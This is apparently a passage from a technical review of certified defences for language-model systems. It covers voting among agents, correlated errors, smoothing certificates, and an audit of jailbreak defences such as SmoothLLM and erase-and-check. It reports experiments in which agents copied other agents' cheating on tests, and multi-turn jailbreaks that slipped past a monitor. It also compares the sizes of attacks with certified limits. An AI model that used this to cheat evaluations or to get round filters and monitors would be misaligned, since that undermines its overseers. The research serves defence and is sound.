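In one experiment, marking a cheat as rejected did not stop it from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A filter that only labels bad messages therefore can't replace one that removes them.

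The closest test of the voting argument used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent read the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated reached 30% after three more rounds, or about 57 agents per network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. If the agents had worked separately, one corrupt agent could have changed only its own vote.

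In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, without seeing any cheating, so the planted agent was not the only cause. The cheating stopped when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Ten agents, fewer than two votes

Separate agents can still fail together. If all ten agents read the same email, one injected paragraph may deceive them all, which would make m ten even though the attacker sent a single message. Models also make similar mistakes without an attacker, partly because their training data is similar.

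Suppose each of n agents is right with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. The share of right answers then has variance

p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

For independent agents the variance is p(1 − p)/n. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this comparison to derive the effective number of independent voters:

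n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent voters. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more agents cannot raise this figure above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Measured values are often this low. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were worth 1.6 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in trading predictions had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 independent models. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy. That prediction implies an individual accuracy of about 60%, so voting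 added almost nothing.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number of voters does not determine how accurate a vote is. Suppose 101 agents are each right 70% of the time. Half the time they all copy one answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The correlation is 0.5, so the effective number is just under two. But the majority is right 70% of the time when they copy and almost always when they don't, so it is right about 85% of the time overall. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which treats the group as n_eff independent voters, gives 73%. Both calculations are for ordinary questions, whereas an attacker will look for inputs on which the agents fail together.

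Discussion increases the correlation between agents. He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, model a debate in which every agent moves part of the way towards the group's average in each round. If ten independent agents each move halfway, the effective number of independent agents falls from 10 to 3.25 after one round and 1.6 after two. The average remains just as accurate in this model, so discussion need not make the answer worse. But a 10–0 vote after discussion may rest on no more evidence than a 6–4 vote before it. The 2m rule would certify the 10–0 vote as safe against four corrupt agents, although one persuasive agent might have produced it.

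He and Yu therefore count independent sources of evidence instead of agreeing agents. For an invoice, these might be the purchase order, the bank's record of the account holder and a telephone call to the supplier. The sources must be hard to corrupt together. Requiring proof can also stop useful work. In an early trial with 40 cases of computer failure, a strict check blocked every unsafe action but also blocked the repair in all 19 cases that needed one.

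### What isolation costs

A vote among isolated agents ignores their reasons. In an example from *The Consensus Trap*, three of five travel agents recommend a sponsored hotel, and the other two notice that it has too few rooms. The two lose the vote, although their objection might have convinced anyone who read it.

*The Consensus Trap* instead has the agents take turns continuing a shared text, so that a correction can influence whoever writes next. This substantially improved accuracy when most of the agents were corrupt. The supporting theorem requires the honest turns to help more than the corrupt turns harm. With three corrupt agents out of five, the least helpful honest turn must have more than 1.5 times the effect of the most harmful corrupt one. The paper measures average effects but not these extremes, so the improvement is not certified.

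Majority votes also discard correct answers when nobody is attacking. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The final vote split 2–1 on 686 of them, and the minority was right on 175 (25.5%). The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, and choosing the minority whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3%. He and colleagues attribute the lost answers to correlated errors. The 25.5% alone does not show this, because three independent voters who are each right 74.5% of the time on yes-or-no questions would produce the same share. Using a language model as judge gave worse results than keeping the majority vote. A small statistical classifier trained on features of the debates was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the majority.

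Isolation blocks warnings as well as bad examples. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test and 30% when they stayed silent.

A company can allow some discussion and still have a certificate if it divides the agents into groups. Agents talk freely within their group but have no contact with other groups, and each group casts one vote. A corrupt agent may control its whole group, but it can change only that group's vote. The table applies the 2m rule to 12 agents when all groups agree.

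| Agents per group | Votes | Corrupt agents a unanimous vote survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |

For payments, the company could also let all the agents discuss the invoice after voting separately, provided the discussion can only change "approve" to "hold". Any certificate for a "hold" vote then remains valid, and honest agents can still raise objections that the vote missed. A corrupt agent could use the discussion to delay genuine payments, but not to release a payment that the vote had stopped.

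## How do certified limits compare with the attacks that work?

Certificates for text cover a few changed words, a short suffix or one or two malicious documents, while many successful attacks on language models rewrite the whole prompt. A certificate gives no guarantee about attacks outside its perturbation set, however clear the vote was. For the kinds of change it does address, it usually understates how large a change the smoothed system can withstand, because the proof must hold for the worst base model that fits the votes. More information about the base model can bring the certified limit closer to the real one, but it cannot extend the certificate to new kinds of attack.

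### Slack in the proof

Suppose a smoothed system takes a majority vote over many copies of a 100-word invoice email, each showing only five random words, and the result for every copy is "hold". The certificate covers at most 12 replaced words. If a fraudster replaces 20, about 68% of the copies show at least one replaced word. In the worst case, which the proof must cover, all of those copies change to "approve", leaving "hold" with 32% of the vote. If only half of them change, "hold" keeps 66% and wins.

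Tests of AdaptDel, the system that deletes more words from longer texts, show a similar gap between certified limits and the attacks that work. On film reviews, its certificates covered 2.9 edits on average when it deleted at least 90% of the words. Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks on 200 reviews and let the attacks exceed the certified number of edits. The table gives the accuracy under attack of AdaptDel and of FreeLB, a defence that trains on altered inputs and has no certificate. Before the attacks, AdaptDel classified 86% to 89% of the reviews correctly and FreeLB 94%.

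| Attack | Kind of change | AdaptDel | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE-I | Word edits, including insertions | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Clare | Word edits, including insertions | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Replaced words | 57.5% | 6.0% |
| TextFooler | Near-synonyms | 48.5% | 10.0% |
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 54.0% | 48.5% |

These figures probably overstate robustness, because a review also counted as robust if the attack reached its limit of 3,000 queries or two hours. AdaptDel's true robustness lies somewhere between its certificates and these figures.

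### Certified sizes and attack sizes

Nasr and colleagues report that the standard version of GCG, an automated attack that appends nonsense to a request, optimises a suffix of 20 tokens. Fluent jailbreaks are much longer. In a collection of public jailbreak prompts that Pratap and colleagues tested, removing 10% of a prompt deleted 39.6 tokens on average, so the average prompt had about 396 tokens.

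The next table compares these sizes with the certified ones.

| What the attacker does | Certified size | Size of attacks that work | Does the certificate cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits words in a text for classification | Average of 1 to 12 edits, depending on the task | Two inserted words in one spam example, often more | Sometimes |
| Adds a nonsense suffix to a request | Up to 30 tokens in tests of erase-and-check, average of 6.4 for a smoothed detector | 20 tokens | Yes with erase-and-check, if its filter recognises the request |
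| Inserts documents into a database | Usually one malicious passage among ten | Five texts per question, enough to fill a context of five passages | Only if few of them reach the model |
| Rewrites the whole prompt | Average of 2.0 replaced tokens | About 396 tokens | No |

The suffix row is the only one where a certificate comfortably matches the attack, and that certificate depends on the filter. SmoothLLM's guarantee for suffixes is weaker because it assumes a sharp breaking point, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra did not find in real attacks.

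Better smoothing would not close the gap in the last row. Turning a plain 16-token request into a 396-token prompt takes at least 380 insertions. To certify robustness to that many insertions, even with a unanimous vote, a deletion defence would have to remove 99.8% of the tokens. About 97% of the copies of the plain request would then be empty.

If a certificate is valid, no attack within its perturbation set can succeed, however the attacker adapts, so adaptive attackers have a strong reason to look outside that set. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

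### The "Breaking the Assumptions" audit

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences, including SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, against jailbreaks written in fluent language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub, Discord and research papers, and added some of their own. The prompts use role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios, rewording and changed opening instructions. In a separate test, they split requests over several turns. The prompts contain no odd string that a defence could remove to make the attack fail.

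The audit ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation and produced 13,800 evaluation records. Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption each defence relies on and predicted what the results would look like if the attacks violated it. They fixed these predictions before inspecting the data.

For SmoothLLM, they predicted that changing characters would not disrupt the attacks, so the vote would reproduce the undefended model's behaviour. For erase-and-check, they predicted that the success rate would stay the same however much text the defence erased, and that the shortened versions of any one prompt would be either all safe or all unsafe.

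The table gives attack success rates in per cent. SmoothLLM used ten copies and changed 10% of the characters.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 |

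For erase-and-check, the mean was 13.16% whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Raising the limit only adds checks, so the unchanged mean implies that the extra checks caught no more attacks. Each prompt's versions were either all safe or all unsafe.

Overall, the attacks succeeded 91 times in 600 with SmoothLLM and 80 times in 600 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise on Phi-4 was larger, from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters leave the request understandable but damage the surface features that trigger a refusal. Voting may also contribute, since a prompt with an 80% chance of working on each copy wins a ten-copy vote 97% of the time.

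A difference as large as the one on Phi-4 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the audit compared 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the increase needs replication before anyone concludes that SmoothLLM makes some models less safe.

With erase-and-check, DeepSeek's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11%, but a filter that only rejects prompts cannot make a model comply more often. Either the runs differed in some other way or the implementation did more than reject prompts. The audit also counts 91 successful jailbreaks among the 283 records in which every shortened version was unsafe. Under the published rule, a prompt is rejected if the filter flags even one version. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, erase-and-check should have blocked all 91, and the attack success rate would be about 8.1% instead of 13.2%.

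The audit has other limits:

- **Judge.** An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the responses, and people checked only a subset.
- **Attackers.** The attackers did not adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.
- **Models.** Four of the six models refused every prompt when undefended, which left no room for improvement. The evidence about protection therefore comes from Phi-4 and Granite.
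- **Relevant records.** Only 3,000 of the 13,800 records concern the undefended models, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check.

The four models that refused everything may have done so because developers trained them on these public prompts or similar ones. When the attackers split a request over four turns, between 5.0% and 75.7% of conversations with these models still ended in a jailbreak, even with a monitor in place. Across all six models, the monitor raised no alarm in 88% of the successful attacks.

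None of this contradicts the theorems, because the prompts fall outside their assumptions. The audit adds evidence that such prompts are easy to find and work on some recent models.

### Why meaning has no agreed distance

To cover rewording, a certificate would need a distance measure that puts texts with the same meaning close together and texts with different meanings far apart. No accepted measure does this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for what attackers try to preserve.

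Which differences between texts matter depends on the decision. Changing an account number doesn't affect whether a message is spam, but it does affect where a payment agent sends money, so no single measure of difference can suit both. People may also disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues introduce their work with a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change a model's verdict on whether the sentence is positive, which they present as a failure. But a polite response may not have helped anyone, and a reader could reasonably find the new sentence less favourable.

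A series of slight rewordings can also turn an instruction into its opposite. If every text in the series had a certificate that covered the next one, the system would give the same answer to the first and last texts. A system that answers both correctly must therefore lack such a certificate for at least one text in the series. The same is true of images, but the path from one image class to another usually passes through many pictures that belong to neither, whereas a single edit can reverse the meaning of a text.

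A defender could measure meaning with a neural network that converts each text into an embedding. But that network can make mistakes too, and an attacker can search for a harmful text whose embedding is close to a harmless text's.

Randomised smoothing also needs noise that turns texts with the same meaning into similar noisy copies. Random paraphrasing would do this perfectly if every wording of a request led to the same distribution of paraphrases. But the paraphraser would then have to recover the meaning of anything an attacker might write, which is the problem the certificate was supposed to solve.

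Existing attempts avoid the difficulty by making assumptions. Certificates based on synonym tables or lists of paraphrases hold only if the attacker keeps to the list. CluCERT, the method by Wang and colleagues that discards altered copies with unusual meanings, relies on two stronger assumptions. One is that two texts whose embeddings are a distance ρ apart receive the same label with probability at least 1 − Lρ, where L is a constant. This assumes that the classifier is already robust to small changes in meaning, as measured by the embedding.

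CluCERT also assumes that discarding copies raises the winning label's share of the vote by at least some amount ε and lowers every other label's share by at least ε. It concludes that the certified radius must then grow, which doesn't quite follow, because the radius is a whole number of words and a small gain may leave it unchanged. The radius is still measured in replaced words. TextBugger, which misspells and replaces words, succeeded against CluCERT 41.3% of the time on film reviews.

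Rewriting a prompt without changing its meaning may not help against a jailbreak. One defence in the audit by Pratap and colleagues rewrites each prompt seven times in this way and takes a vote. The mean attack success rate was 16.00%, no better than the 13.33% without a defence, because a faithful rewrite also preserves the harmful request. A useful distance between prompts would need to reflect what the writer is trying to obtain. It would have to place a long role-play prompt close to the plain request it disguises, although most of the content differs, and far from an innocent story with the same characters.

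### What a partial guarantee is worth

Defenders of certificates can reply that a certificate sets a floor, because its guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. On film reviews, FreeLB did better than AdaptDel against two attacks, but its accuracy fell to 6% and 10% against two others. A company that had tested FreeLB against only the first two would have chosen the wrong defence. However, AdaptDel's guaranteed accuracy is much lower than its measured accuracy, because its certificates on these reviews cover only about three edits on average.

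Another reply is that certificates remove easy attacks. This is reasonable for text classifiers, since anyone can misspell a word or swap in a synonym, but less convincing for jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise its 20 tokens. Copying a role-play prompt from a public forum takes no queries, and prompts of this kind succeeded 56 times in 100 against undefended Granite. Blocking suffixes is still useful, because a suffix is easy to reuse once someone has published it, but it leaves the easiest attacks available.

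The best defence of certificates is that they work where inputs are structured, as with the payment gate in *CAGE*. An attacker cannot reword a number. A company can also compare its declared limits with the errors its systems actually make, which nobody can do for every way of phrasing a request.

For ordinary text, how much accuracy drops depends heavily on the task. The table shows what Huang and colleagues measured when AdaptDel deleted at least 90% or 95% of the words. A misclassified text counts as zero in the average number of certified edits.

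| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy at 90% | Certified edits at 90% | Accuracy at 95% | Certified edits at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting star ratings (Yelp) | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 | 48.4% | 1.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 | 85.3% | 4.3 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.7 | 96.2% | 9.6 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.3 | 97.7% | 11.6 |

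For spam, smoothing certifies an average of 11.6 edits while barely reducing accuracy. That is enough to cover an inserted eight-word sentence such as "Invoices from this supplier need no purchase order". For star ratings, certifying an average of 1.4 edits lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points. A payment decision would probably resemble the star ratings more than the spam filter, because it depends on a few exact details that deletion would usually remove.

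Certification also requires many model runs. AdaptDel used 5,000 runs per text, which took two to four seconds with a small classifier on an A100 graphics processor. If an agent took ten seconds and cost one cent per run, 5,000 runs would take about 14 hours without parallel processing and cost $50 per email. A clear vote can certify several words with far fewer runs, but even 100 runs would multiply the cost of processing each email by 100.

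The risk of false assurance is harder to measure. Cullen and colleagues argue that a company currently learns something reliable about an incoming input only when the input has no certificate. They also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can use the certified radius to skip changes that are certain to fail. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

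A company that certifies its email filter against six edits should still test it with whole injected paragraphs. Against single-prompt jailbreaks, the choice of model may matter more than the choice of defence. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, jailbreak success rates ranged from 0% to 56% across undefended models, while the average rates for the five defences tested on single prompts were all between 10.66% and 16.00%.
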